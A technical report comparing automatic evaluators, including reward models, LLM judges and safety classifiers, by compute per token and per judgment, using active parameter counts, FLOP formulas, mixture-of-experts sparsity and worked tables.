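# Comparing Automatic Evaluators by Inference Compute: Active Parameter Count as a Proxy for Cost

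## Automatic evaluators and what it takes to run one

An automatic evaluator is a model that scores, compares, verifies or classifies the outputs of other models in place of a human. Most evaluators are large language models or are built from them. Developers use them to grade benchmark answers, screen conversations for harmful content, and supply the reward signal when training another model. Evaluators differ in quality, which researchers usually measure as agreement with human labels or another reference, and in how much computation each judgment takes. Because computation is awkward to measure directly, researchers often substitute the number of *active parameters*, which are the weights a model uses to compute a single token (a word or piece of a word).

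*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an evaluator as a function that takes an input (p, q, R) and returns an output (c, j). Here p is the protocol, meaning the instructions and marking criteria; q is the original question; R is the set of responses to evaluate; c is an optional written critique; and j is the judgment. The protocol determines what R contains and what form j takes. In a pairwise comparison, R holds two responses and j is "A" or "B". In a single rating, R holds one response and j is a whole number from 1 to 5. In verification, the evaluator decides whether a response is correct, with or without a reference answer. In step-level evaluation, it looks for errors in a response that has already been split into steps. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice more loosely, so that the input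 may be an image or a video and the output a score, a choice, a label or a sentence.

### Types of evaluator

Neither definition settles how the model arrives at j, and the cost depends heavily on that.

A scalar reward model scores a response without writing any text. In the usual construction, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers add a small linear layer that converts a language model's final hidden state (its internal representation of what it has read) into a single number r for each response. They train the model on pairs of responses in which a human preferred one, setting the probability that response 1 is preferred to response 2 as σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

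Single-pass classifiers are closely related. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small moderation model that takes the content to check and a policy phrased as a yes/no question. The software converts the model's next-token scores for "yes" and "no" into a probability. *CoPE-B-A4B*, another moderation model, answers "1" if the content meets the policy's criteria and "0" otherwise.

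This report uses "judge" only for an evaluator that writes its verdict as text. Some judges write very little. A well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which Lambert reproduces, asks for a short comparison of two answers and then a letter for the winner or for a tie. Xu and colleagues built their FARE family of evaluators on base models that produce little or no "thinking" text, because some uses need a fast answer. Users can also prompt FARE to skip the critique.

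Other judges reason at length before giving a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that do this, taking a written policy and a piece of content and working through how the policy applies. A traditional safety classifier learns the boundary from thousands of labelled examples, without being given the policy, and has to be retrained when the policy changes.

The extra text does not always improve the verdict, which is one reason to plot cost against agreement. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran the same Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) as judges with reasoning switched on and off, across three benchmarks of paired responses. Reasoning helped most for the tokens it used in mathematics and coding, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. On safety and knowledge questions the gains were small and sometimes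 negative, and in some of the failures the reasoning had introduced irrelevant considerations. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Tokens, forward passes and FLOPs

Language models process text as tokens, which Kiely describes in *LLM Inference Mechanics* as numbers that each represent a word or part of a word. A parameter, or weight, is a number that is set during training and stays fixed while the model runs. A forward pass runs the input through the model's layers once. In a model that generates text, it ends with a score for every possible next token.

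A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. Most of the FLOPs in a forward pass come from multiplying token vectors by weight matrices. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives 2BDF FLOPs for multiplying B token vectors of length D by a matrix with D rows and F columns. The matrix holds D × F weights, so each weight accounts for one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the common rule of two FLOPs per active parameter per token.

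A model generates text one token at a time, appending each token to the input before predicting the next. To avoid reprocessing all the earlier tokens at every step, practical systems store two vectors, a key and a value, for each past token at each layer. The attention mechanism reads from this store, called the KV cache, when the model processes later tokens.

The cache divides the work into two stages, which Meta (2025) describes in an engineering article. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, handling many tokens in parallel, and fills the cache. During decoding, it produces new tokens one at a time, each with its own forward pass. Prefill strains the hardware's arithmetic units, while decoding strains its memory.

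In a hypothetical example, an evaluator receives a 2,000-token prompt. A scalar reward model or a single-pass classifier only runs prefill. A judge that writes a 50-token verdict adds about 50 sequential forward passes. A judge that reasons for 3,000 tokens adds about 3,000 passes and generates more tokens than the prompt contains.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts layers

These models are transformers. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) describes a transformer layer as an attention block, through which each token draws on the others, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights of both parts.

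A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model keeps the attention block and replaces the single feed-forward network with several parallel ones, the experts. A small router decides which of them handle a given token. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) writes the layer's output as

y = Σₙ gₙ(x) Eₙ(x)

where x is the token's vector, Eₙ(x) is the output of expert n, and gₙ(x) is the weight that the router gives that expert. The router is typically one linear layer, followed by a softmax (which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one) and a top-k step that keeps only the k largest.

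In a hypothetical layer with eight experts, the router picks two for each token. Suppose it gives expert 3 a weight of 0.55 and expert 7 a weight of 0.25 for one token, with the other six sharing the remaining 0.20. The top-k step sets those six weights to zero, so the output is 0.55 E₃(x) + 0.25 E₇(x), and the hardware does no arithmetic for the other six experts. The next token may go to experts 1 and 3. Each layer has its own router and experts, so the next layer makes a new selection.

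If the attention block has 10 million weights and each expert has 30 million, the layer stores 10 + 8 × 30 = 250 million weights, ignoring the tiny router. Each token uses 10 + 2 × 30 = 70 million of them, or 28%. A dense layer with 250 million weights would do about 3.6 times as much arithmetic per token.

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) presents a real model of this shape, with eight experts in each layer and two used per token. Guruprakash and Krithika put it at 47 billion total parameters and about 13 billion active, which is also 28%. The share is above two eighths because every token uses the attention weights, regardless of which experts are selected. Newer models are often much sparser. CoPE-B-A4B uses 8 of 128 experts and 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of 116.8 billion, a little over 4%, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b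 Model Card* (2025).

### Why running cost matters

Each judgment costs very little, but the expense grows with repetition, as in *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Allen Institute for AI. *How2Everything* measures how well models write step-by-step instructions for real tasks, such as selling a share in a jointly owned apartment, using a benchmark of 7,000 tasks taken from web pages. For each task, a judge receives the goal, a reference procedure and the model's procedure, and lists any critical failure, meaning an omission or error serious enough to stop the reader reaching the goal. A procedure passes if the list is empty.

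The researchers first had three people label 200 examples, at a total cost of $3,600, and compared several automatic judges with the majority label. GPT-5 did best, agreeing with it 83.0% of the time. This was slightly below the human range, since each annotator agreed with the others between 84.7% and 88.5% of the time. Grading all 7,000 examples with GPT-5 cost about $15, or a fifth of a cent per judgment.

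Fifteen dollars is a small cost for one model, but Chang and colleagues also wanted to follow models through training. For one analysis they scored nine checkpoints from each of five training runs, and at GPT-5's rate those 45 gradings would cost $675. They also wanted to use the judge's scores as a reward in reinforcement learning, which requires grading new responses at every step, and their training set held 100,000 tasks. Another concern was that results are hard to reproduce when the judge is available only through a company's API.

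They therefore distilled GPT-5 into Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by training it to imitate 73,000 of GPT-5's judgments. If each judgment cost the same fifth of a cent, the labels cost roughly $160, about the price of grading the benchmark ten or eleven times. The resulting model, How2Judge, agreed with the human majority on 80.5% of the 200 examples and with GPT-5 on 90.5%.

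How2Judge's loss of 2.5 points to GPT-5 amounts to five verdicts on 200 examples. The two judges disagreed on 19 examples, with GPT-5 matching the human majority on 12 and How2Judge on 7. Chance would often produce a split like that. The test set is too small to show whether How2Judge is worse, but any loss is probably modest. When How2Judge then served as the reward in training, three models each gained more than 10 points on the benchmark. Those gains persisted when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same outputs.

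During reinforcement learning, the evaluator uses hardware that could otherwise be used for training. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to judge each round of a search agent's work. Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, one of them reserved for the judge, compared with 8.8 hours on four GPUs for the standard method. The paper reports this as a 33% increase in running time, but GPU-hours, which are closer to what a laboratory pays for, rose by two thirds, from 35.2 to 58.5.

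Companies that screen live traffic face the same compute constraints on a larger scale. OpenAI says that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. It considers a reasoning judge too demanding to run on all content, and in areas such as biology and self-harm it uses small, fast classifiers to select material for the larger model to review.

### Choosing one number for cost

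Price is the obvious single measure for comparing a reward model, a one-token classifier, How2Judge and a reasoning judge. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, estimates the cost of its judges by multiplying the tokens they read and write by public API prices. This estimate accounts for the amount of text, but it changes whenever a provider changes its prices, and those prices include a margin unrelated to computation. Running time and energy are closer to the physical resources used, but someone has to measure them, and the result holds only for one machine and configuration.

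The active parameter count avoids these difficulties. Developers publish it for most open models. The gpt-oss model card lists it beside the total, as does the documentation page for Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), which gives 3.8 billion for both because the model is dense. Looking up the count doesn't require a GPU, and it doesn't change over time. The two-FLOP rule also links it directly to the amount of arithmetic, which is not true of the total count in an MoE model. Xu and colleagues use the active count when they report that FARE-20B, with 3.6 billion active parameters, outperforms dense 70-billion-parameter judges with "nearly 20x fewer active parameters", although the ratio by total parameters is only 3.5. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025), a study of what it takes to deploy that model, goes further and normalises performance by the fraction of parameters that are active.

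By this measure, Shieldstral and CoPE-B-A4B use the same compute per token, with 3.8 billion active parameters each, although CoPE-B-A4B stores more than six times as many weights. GPT-5 can't be compared this way because OpenAI does not publish parameter counts for its closed models.

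## What an active parameter count measures

### The two-FLOP rule

Almost all of a transformer's weights sit in matrices, where each weight costs one multiplication and one addition per token. Summing over all the matrices that a token passes through gives

FLOPs per token ≈ 2N

where N is the number of weights in those matrices.

The usual reference for this estimate is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The paper reports how a language model's prediction error falls as its size, training data and training compute grow, work that required a quick way to estimate compute for models of many shapes. In its standard transformer, with L layers and token vectors of length d (the model's width), each layer has 4d² attention weights and 8d² feed-forward weights. The model therefore has N = 12Ld² weights, and a forward pass takes 24Ld², or 2N, FLOPs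 per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much arithmetic, so training takes about 6N FLOPs per token, while an evaluator runs only the forward pass and takes 2N.

Their fuller expression for the forward pass has a second term:

FLOPs per token ≈ 2N + 2Lnd

where n is the number of tokens in the context. The extra term covers the part of attention in which a token's vectors meet the keys and values of other tokens. No weights take part in that step, so a parameter count can't reflect it, and it grows with the length of the text. Its size relative to 2N is n/(12d). For a model 1,600 wide and a context of 1,024 tokens, the length that Kaplan and colleagues mostly used, that comes to about 5%, and they left the term out of their compute estimates.

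### The rule for mixture-of-experts models

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a theoretical model of what it costs to serve language models at different speeds, extends the rule to MoE models. The arithmetic is 2N_active, with

N_active = N_attention + N_feed-forward / s + N_unembedding

Here s is the sparsity factor, the number of experts in a layer divided by the number each token uses. The unembedding matrix, or output table, turns the model's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Erdil divides only the feed-forward weights by s, because every token uses all the other weights.

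The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* breaks down the parameters of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models by component, so the formula can be checked against them. The per-token feed-forward row and the bottom row below are calculated from the card's figures.

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 24 | 36 | 1.5 |
| Experts per layer | 32 | 128 | 4 |
| Experts used per token | 4 | 4 | 1 |
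| Feed-forward weights, stored | 19.12B | 114.71B | 6.0 |
| Feed-forward weights, used per token | 2.39B | 3.58B | 1.5 |
| Attention weights | 0.64B | 0.96B | 1.5 |
| Output table | 0.58B | 0.58B | 1 |
| Total parameters | 20.91B | 116.83B | 5.6 |
| Active parameters | 3.61B | 5.13B | 1.4 |
| FLOPs per token (2N) | 7.2 billion | 10.3 billion | 1.4 |

The three components that each token uses add up to OpenAI's published active counts, to within rounding.

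The table also shows why gpt-oss-120b is 5.6 times the size of gpt-oss-20b but does only 1.4 times the arithmetic per token. The two models have the same width and the same expert size (about 25 million weights), and both use four experts per layer for each token, so a layer does the same arithmetic in either model. The larger model has 1.5 times as many layers, which increases its arithmetic, and four times as many experts in each layer, which increases only its storage. The output table is the same size in both models, which lowers the arithmetic ratio from 1.5 to 1.4.

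A dense model can need more compute per token than a much larger sparse model. How2Judge, the dense 8-billion-parameter judge that Chang and colleagues distilled from GPT-5, needs roughly 15 billion FLOPs per token. That is about one and a half times as many as gpt-oss-120b, which stores more than ten times as many weights.

Dividing by a single sparsity factor only works when every layer has experts and every expert is optional. Many models keep a few dense layers, or add a shared expert that processes every token. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang et al., 2025) counts dense and MoE layers separately and includes the shared expert in full. It leaves out the router, which is small enough to ignore.

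### What the rule omits

The attention term is the main omission, and evaluators often read long inputs, such as a policy, a conversation, a reference answer, or several responses at once. Erdil puts the term at 4 × layers × heads × head dimension × input length, which is double the coefficient that Kaplan and colleagues used. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also notes that Kaplan's figure differs from later ones. Comparing a token with one earlier key takes two FLOPs per element, and adding in the matching value takes two more, for a total of four. But a token can only attend to what comes before it, so the average token in a text attends to half the full length. The average cost is therefore half of Erdil's figure, which matches Kaplan's.

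For the gpt-oss models, the model card gives enough detail to calculate this term. Each layer has 64 attention heads of dimension 64. Half of the layers attend to the whole context, and the other half only to a window of 128 tokens. For a token preceded by 2,000 others, attention adds about 0.6 billion FLOPs in gpt-oss-120b and 0.4 billion in gpt-oss-20b, which is 6% of 2N in each case. At 10,000 tokens, attention adds nearly 30% of 2N, and at around 35,000 it equals 2N, so the rule gives half the true figure.

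The ratio between the two models hardly changes, though. The attention term is 1.5 times as large in gpt-oss-120b because it has 1.5 times as many layers of the same design. Even at 131,072 tokens, the longest context the models support, the ratio of total arithmetic is about 1.5. Underestimating both models' arithmetic matters less for a comparison if both estimates are too low by the same proportion, which is likely only when the models have similar attention designs.

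The amount of arithmetic that attention requires varies with a model's design. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese MoE model, stores compressed vectors in its KV cache to save memory, and Erdil calculates that this makes the arithmetic of attention four times what it would be in an ordinary transformer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on an MoE model that DeepSeek released that September, describes a sparse attention system in which each token attends to a selection of earlier positions. Lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises that model's arithmetic per written token by only a quarter, though DeepSeek gives low-precision operations less weight in this calculation. For that model, 2N remains a fair estimate at context lengths where it is far off for gpt-oss.

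An estimate based on active parameters also misses some of the computation in speculative decoding, where a small draft module proposes several tokens and the full model checks them in one pass, discarding the ones it rejects. The hardware has done the arithmetic for the discarded tokens, but they don't appear in the output, so multiplying 2N by the number of output tokens gives too low a total.

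### Which weights count as active

Developers define "active" differently, and they disagree most often about how to count the two vocabulary tables. The input table, or embedding, holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model only looks up the row it needs, which takes almost no arithmetic. The output table is usually the same size, but the model multiplies its final vector by the whole table, which takes two FLOPs per weight.

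Kaplan and colleagues left both tables out of N because this gave them cleaner trends. The 2022 Chinchilla study counted all the parameters, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes Kaplan's omission as one of the main reasons the two studies disagreed about how fast model size should grow with compute.

This matters more for smaller models. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports results under three conventions, and the two tables make up between 15% and 67% of all parameters in its models. At the upper end, leaving out both tables reduces the count to a third of the total, and leaving out only the input table reduces it to two thirds. The same model could therefore appear to use three times as much compute in one paper as in another.

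OpenAI counts the output table as active but not the input table, which matches the arithmetic. Under that convention, gpt-oss-120b has 1.42 times the active parameters of gpt-oss-20b. The ratio would be 1.50 if neither table were counted (4.55 billion to 3.03 billion) and 1.36 if both were (5.71 billion to 4.19 billion). These differences are small, but a reader who takes counts from several model cards may unknowingly mix conventions.

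*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety classifier that scores a conversation in one forward pass, and compares its compute with that of seven other models, starting from this section's rule of two FLOPs per active parameter per token. The paper takes active counts from model cards where possible, and otherwise from configuration files or the shapes of the stored weights. The classifier's 3.2 billion active parameters include its input table, but the 3.6 billion listed for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard do not. Including the table in both counts would widen the gap between the two counts from 13% to 31%.

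Their list also shows that headline figures are imprecise. Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B are both dense, but the list gives them 25.6 billion and 7.57 billion active parameters, rather than the 27 billion and 8 billion in their names. It gives Shieldstral 3.43 billion, a tenth less than the 3.8 billion in Mistral's documentation. Shieldstral and CoPE-B-A4B are tied at 3.8 billion active parameters only if we use each developer's own figure.

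The output table may not belong in the count for every token, either. When a model reads a prompt, it needs next-token scores only at the last position, so the software can skip the output table at earlier positions. Ovalle and colleagues calculate the output step separately for this or a similar reason. For a classifier that reads 2,000 tokens and writes one, the parameter count that excludes both the input and output tables best matches the arithmetic the model performs.

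#### Memory read by lookup

Some recent models contain lookup tables much larger than the input embedding. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network, or backbone, and another 196 billion in a module called Engram. According to the deployment guide *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* from vLLM, an open-source serving project, two of the model's layers each have a table of about 384 million rows. The model uses the last two, three or four tokens of the text to look up rows, then mixes those rows into its calculation.

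Each token needs only a few of those rows, so Engram adds very little arithmetic and can reasonably be left out of the active count. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026), which covers another serving system, reports that the system's developers could move the tables out of GPU memory entirely and still generate text at a comparable speed. It is less clear which total to use. The model has 552 billion parameters without Engram and 748 billion with it, and neither figure includes the roughly 14 billion in the draft module for speculative decoding.

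#### One model with two active counts

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also has no single active parameter count. DeepSeek (2026) announced it with 8 billion active parameters for input and 16 billion for output. The model has 40 layers, and DeepSeek calls the lower 20 an encoder and the upper 20 a decoder. In an ordinary transformer, a prompt token must pass through every layer, because each layer computes its own keys and values for later tokens to attend to. In DeepSeek's model, the decoder's long-range keys and values come directly from the encoder's final output, so most prompt tokens need to pass through only the lower 20 layers. Tokens the model writes pass through all 40.

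The choice between DeepSeek's input and output figures affects comparisons with other models. GLM-5.3-Flash, another open MoE model, has 18 billion active parameters, which is 2.25 times DeepSeek's input figure but only 1.1 times its output figure. A fair average for DeepSeek depends on the mix of input and output tokens. For a judge with a 2,000-token prompt and a 50-token verdict, the average over all tokens is 8.2 billion. If the judge reasons for 3,000 tokens instead, the average is 12.8 billion.

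DeepSeek seems to have used an average. In its technical report, it says the new base model has a quarter of the activated parameters of the earlier DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion according to the copy of the model card in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. Eight billion would be about a sixth of that and 16 billion about a third, while their midpoint, 12 billion, is about a quarter.

The lower figure also depends on the serving software. In LMSYS's system, the operator has to switch on the option to skip the upper layers for most of the prompt. Skipping them is an approximation, since they would otherwise have computed some short-range attention states. On prompts of 8,000 tokens, the option halved the active count but raised reading speed by only 37% on one type of GPU and 56% on another.

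### HAKARI-Bench

*HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) explains its use of the proxy more fully than most papers do. It compares 55 retrieval models, which find documents relevant to a query, on 551 tasks. Eleven of the models are rerankers, which score a document's relevance to a query, much as a scalar reward model scores a response.

Tateno records active and total parameters for each model. The active count covers the weights that do arithmetic for every token. It excludes the input embedding table, because looking up a row requires no matrix calculations. The total includes the table and indicates how much memory the model needs. Apart from one keyword-matching method, the models have about a billion parameters or fewer, and embedding tables can be a large share of the total in models that small. A dense model can therefore have an active count well below its total, which would be unusual among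 the larger evaluators.

Tateno does not measure speed, which depends heavily on hardware, batch size, sequence length, parallelism and whether fast attention code is available for the model. Finding every model's best speed under equal conditions would be difficult, and a poor measurement could lead readers to choose the wrong model. Tateno therefore offers active parameters as a first-order approximation of relative compute, and warns that parameter count alone does not determine how fast a model runs.

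### The argument for the proxy

The step from parameters to cost, which Tateno treats cautiously, can be written out. Ignoring the attention term, an evaluator with A active parameters that processes T tokens per judgment does 2AT FLOPs. If each FLOP costs c on the machine that runs it, in dollars, seconds or joules, then the ratio of costs between two evaluators is

cost₁ / cost₂ = (A₁ / A₂) × (T₁ / T₂) × (c₁ / c₂)

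Someone who compares active parameters keeps the first factor and assumes that the other two are close to one. That assumption rests on three premises:

1. The evaluators process similar numbers of tokens per judgment.
2. Arithmetic sets the cost, rather than memory or communication between chips.
3. The hardware, numerical precision and software are comparable.

If all three hold, the ratio of active parameters approximates the ratio of costs.

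Evaluators judging the same item use similar numbers of tokens only if their prompts are similar in length. This rules out using active parameter count to compare a judge that reads a long policy with a classifier that learned the policy in training, unless the judge can reuse its computation on the policy across items. The evaluators also have to write similar amounts, which the same reasoning effort setting doesn't guarantee, and take the same number of samples per verdict. Their tokenizers have to split text into similar numbers of tokens. If a model has different active parameter counts for reading and writing, the ratio of input to output tokens has to be similar too.

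Arithmetic sets the cost only if the chips spend most of their time in use calculating. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, a step takes as long as reading the weights from memory or doing the arithmetic, whichever is slower. One reading of the weights can serve many sequences at once, so arithmetic takes longer only when the batch is large enough. If a model is spread over several chips, they must also spend little time passing results to each other.

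Two dense models at the same batch size and precision keep roughly the same cost ratio even when memory is the bottleneck, because reading the weights and doing the arithmetic are both proportional to the parameter count N. That isn't guaranteed for an MoE model, because different tokens in a batch use different experts and the hardware may have to read far more weights than any one token uses. Li and colleagues treat the total parameter count as a separate running cost, since all the experts have to sit in GPU memory.

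The premise about comparable conditions is needed because the price of a FLOP varies. Chips differ in how many FLOPs they perform per second and in how much they cost to rent. Cost also depends on numerical precision. When DeepSeek plots its models' FLOPs, it counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. By that weighting, a 16-bit evaluator could cost four times as much as a 4-bit one with the same active parameter count. Software determines how much of a chip's capacity a model uses, so a new architecture with immature code may cost more per FLOP than an old one. The premise holds if the cost per useful FLOP is about the same, even when set-ups differ.

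The larger the gap in active parameters between two models, the less closely the premises have to hold. FARE-20B has about a nineteenth of the active parameters of a dense 70-billion-parameter judge, so it would still be cheaper if it generated five times as much text and each FLOP cost twice as much. The gap between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b is only 1.4-fold, so the smaller model would lose its advantage if it processed 50% more tokens.

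## From compute per token to compute per judgment

gpt-oss-20b uses slightly less compute per token than gpt-oss-120b, but it can easily use more in total if it writes more tokens. *TRACE* (2026), a method for assessing the reasoning that models write, reports that in one experiment this reasoning averaged 846 tokens for gpt-oss-20b and 503 for gpt-oss-120b, counted with the same tokenizer. Generating that many tokens takes 6.1 TFLOP for the smaller model and 5.2 TFLOP for the larger, so ranking the two by active parameter count puts them in the wrong order.

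Those models were not acting as judges, and judges differ even more in how much they write. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran three language models as judges that grade answers against a rubric, one criterion at a time. Each model read between 11.0 and 12.1 million prompt tokens, but OpenAI's Luna wrote 0.9 million tokens, a Gemini model 3.3 million and a DeepSeek model 4.3 million, almost five times as many as Luna.

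Limiting output length doesn't always make evaluators comparable. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, allowed ten tokens for a quick verdict. Models that always reason used all ten on reasoning and never reached a verdict.

### The formula

Suppose an evaluator with A active parameters reads R tokens and then writes S separate verdicts of W tokens each. Then

compute per judgment ≈ 2A × (R + S × W) + attention

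W is 0 for a scalar reward model and 0 or 1 for a single-pass classifier. Most judges write one verdict, so S is usually 1. S is larger under self-consistency, in which the judge samples several verdicts independently and the majority wins.

The formula applies when the prompt is processed once and all the samples reuse the KV cache from prefill. If the software processes the prompt again for every sample, the compute is 2A × S × (R + W). Take a hypothetical judge with 4 billion active parameters, a 2,000-token prompt and 500-token verdicts. One verdict takes 20 TFLOP. Eight verdicts take 48 TFLOP if they share the cache and 160 TFLOP if they don't.

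For a model like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has one active count for reading and another for writing, each count multiplies its own tokens.

### Reusing a policy prompt

R includes everything in the prompt, and much of it may be the same for every item. A judge that screens conversations might read a long policy followed by a short message. In an ordinary language model, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the policy's part of the KV cache is the same for every item. The software can compute it once and reuse it. With P policy tokens, I item tokens and M items, the average number of prompt tokens processed per item falls from P + I to I + P/M, which is close to I when M is large.

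The saving can be as large as the compute used for the rest of the judgment. For a judge with 3.6 billion active parameters, reprocessing a 2,000-token policy for every item would add 14.4 TFLOP per item.

A provider can reuse the computation for shared text only if that text comes first in the prompt and matches token for token, because a difference at any token changes the computation for every token after it. The cache also has to stay in memory between requests. In the rubric study, Luna's provider served 80% of the prompt tokens from its cache and DeepSeek's providers served 68%, while no cached tokens were reported for Gemini.

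Cached text still requires some compute because every new token attends to it. The attention term therefore depends on the full length of the context, including the cached part.

### Iris Content Guard

Ovalle and colleagues built a safety classifier, Iris Content Guard, that needs neither a long prompt nor a written verdict. It learned its policy in training, so its input is only the conversation. Its output is 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. Two linear layers, one for user requests and one for assistant responses, compute these scores from the hidden state at the end of the relevant message.

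The developers started from their own 32-layer MoE model, with 256 experts in each MoE layer and 8 used per token. They tested how well each layer's internal representations predicted policy violations. Layer 18 did better than the last layer, so they removed the 14 layers above it. They also kept only the 128 most-used experts in each remaining MoE layer. Removing layers reduced the arithmetic per token, but removing experts reduced only the storage, because each token still uses eight experts. The resulting model has 28.7 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active.

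Ovalle and colleagues trained on about 60,000 records labelled by a jury of language models and about 107,000 labelled with the probabilities from a larger 52-layer teacher. Training shifts the compute for applying the policy from each judgment to the training stage.

The paper compares Iris with seven other models on 7,533 requests and responses. It calculates compute, including attention and the output step, from the tokens each model processed in the evaluation, and assumes that prompted models reuse the policy. The figures for the other models are lower bounds because the researchers didn't record tokens from retries. The active-count ratios in this table are calculated from the paper's counts.

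| Evaluator (reasoning effort) | Active parameters | Tokens written | TFLOP per item | Active count relative to Iris | Compute relative to Iris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 3.2B | 0 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shieldstral | 3.43B | 1 | 19.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (low) | 3.6B | 146 | 14.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (high) | 3.6B | 1,758 | 29.9 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
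| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b (low) | 5.1B | 125 | 21.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b (high) | 5.1B | 875 | 31.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 7.57B | 12 | 27.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (50) | 8B in, 16B out | 334 | 42.3 | 2.5 / 5.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (100) | 8B in, 16B out | 627 | 52.5 | 2.5 / 5.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (low) | 18B | 20 | 64.2 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (max) | 18B | 930 | 98.4 | 5.6 | 10.0 |
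| Qwen3.8-27B (low) | 25.6B | 554 | 127.5 | 8.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (xhigh) | 25.6B | 766 | 140.3 | 8.0 | 14.2 |

Iris and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b have almost the same number of active parameters, 3.2 and 3.6 billion. But at high effort gpt-oss-safeguard-20b uses three times as much compute per judgment, 29.9 TFLOP against 9.8. Most of the difference comes from reasoning, since writing 1,758 tokens takes about 17 TFLOP. The active parameter count is also the same for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at high and low effort, although low effort needs half the compute.

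Active parameter count can also overstate a model's relative compute. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B has more than twice the active parameters of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, but it writes only 12 tokens per judgment and uses slightly less compute than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b does at high effort. It uses 1.9 times as much compute as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b does at low effort, which is close to the 2.1 ratio of their active parameters.

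With every reasoning model at its highest setting, active parameter counts put 26 of the 28 pairs formed by the eight evaluators in the same order as compute per judgment. The two exceptions are Qwen3Guard against each of the gpt-oss models. At the lower settings, the only exception is gpt-oss-safeguard-20b against Shieldstral, whose active counts differ by 5%. Active counts understate the range of compute, since they span a factor of 8 while compute per judgment spans a factor of 14.

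#### Checking the two-FLOP rule

Five of the models ran at two effort settings, so we can use them to check the rule. For each model, dividing the extra compute by the extra tokens written gives the compute per additional token, which should be close to 2A. Extending the line through the two settings back to zero written tokens estimates the compute used for reading. The figures below are calculated from the table above.

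| Model | Extra tokens | Extra TFLOP | GFLOP per extra token | Predicted (2A) | Excess | Reading, as share of compute at the higher effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 910 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 36.0 | 4% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 293 | 10.2 | 34.8 | 32.0 | 9% | 58% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 212 | 12.8 | 60.4 | 51.2 | 18% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 750 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 31% | 63% |
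| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1,612 | 15.3 | 9.5 | 7.2 | 32% | 44% |

A GFLOP is a billion floating-point operations. The 2A rule works well for GLM-5.3-Flash and reasonably well for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose sparse attention limits the compute needed for a long context. This comparison tests how well 2A approximates a fuller calculation. It doesn't test that calculation against hardware, because Ovalle and colleagues computed the FLOPs rather than measuring them.

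Attention to the policy, the conversation and the earlier reasoning probably explains much of the excess in the other models. Attention could account for the whole gap in the gpt-oss models only if the average generated token had about 10,000 to 12,000 tokens before it. Half as many tokens would be enough if the calculation ignored the short attention window in half of the layers.

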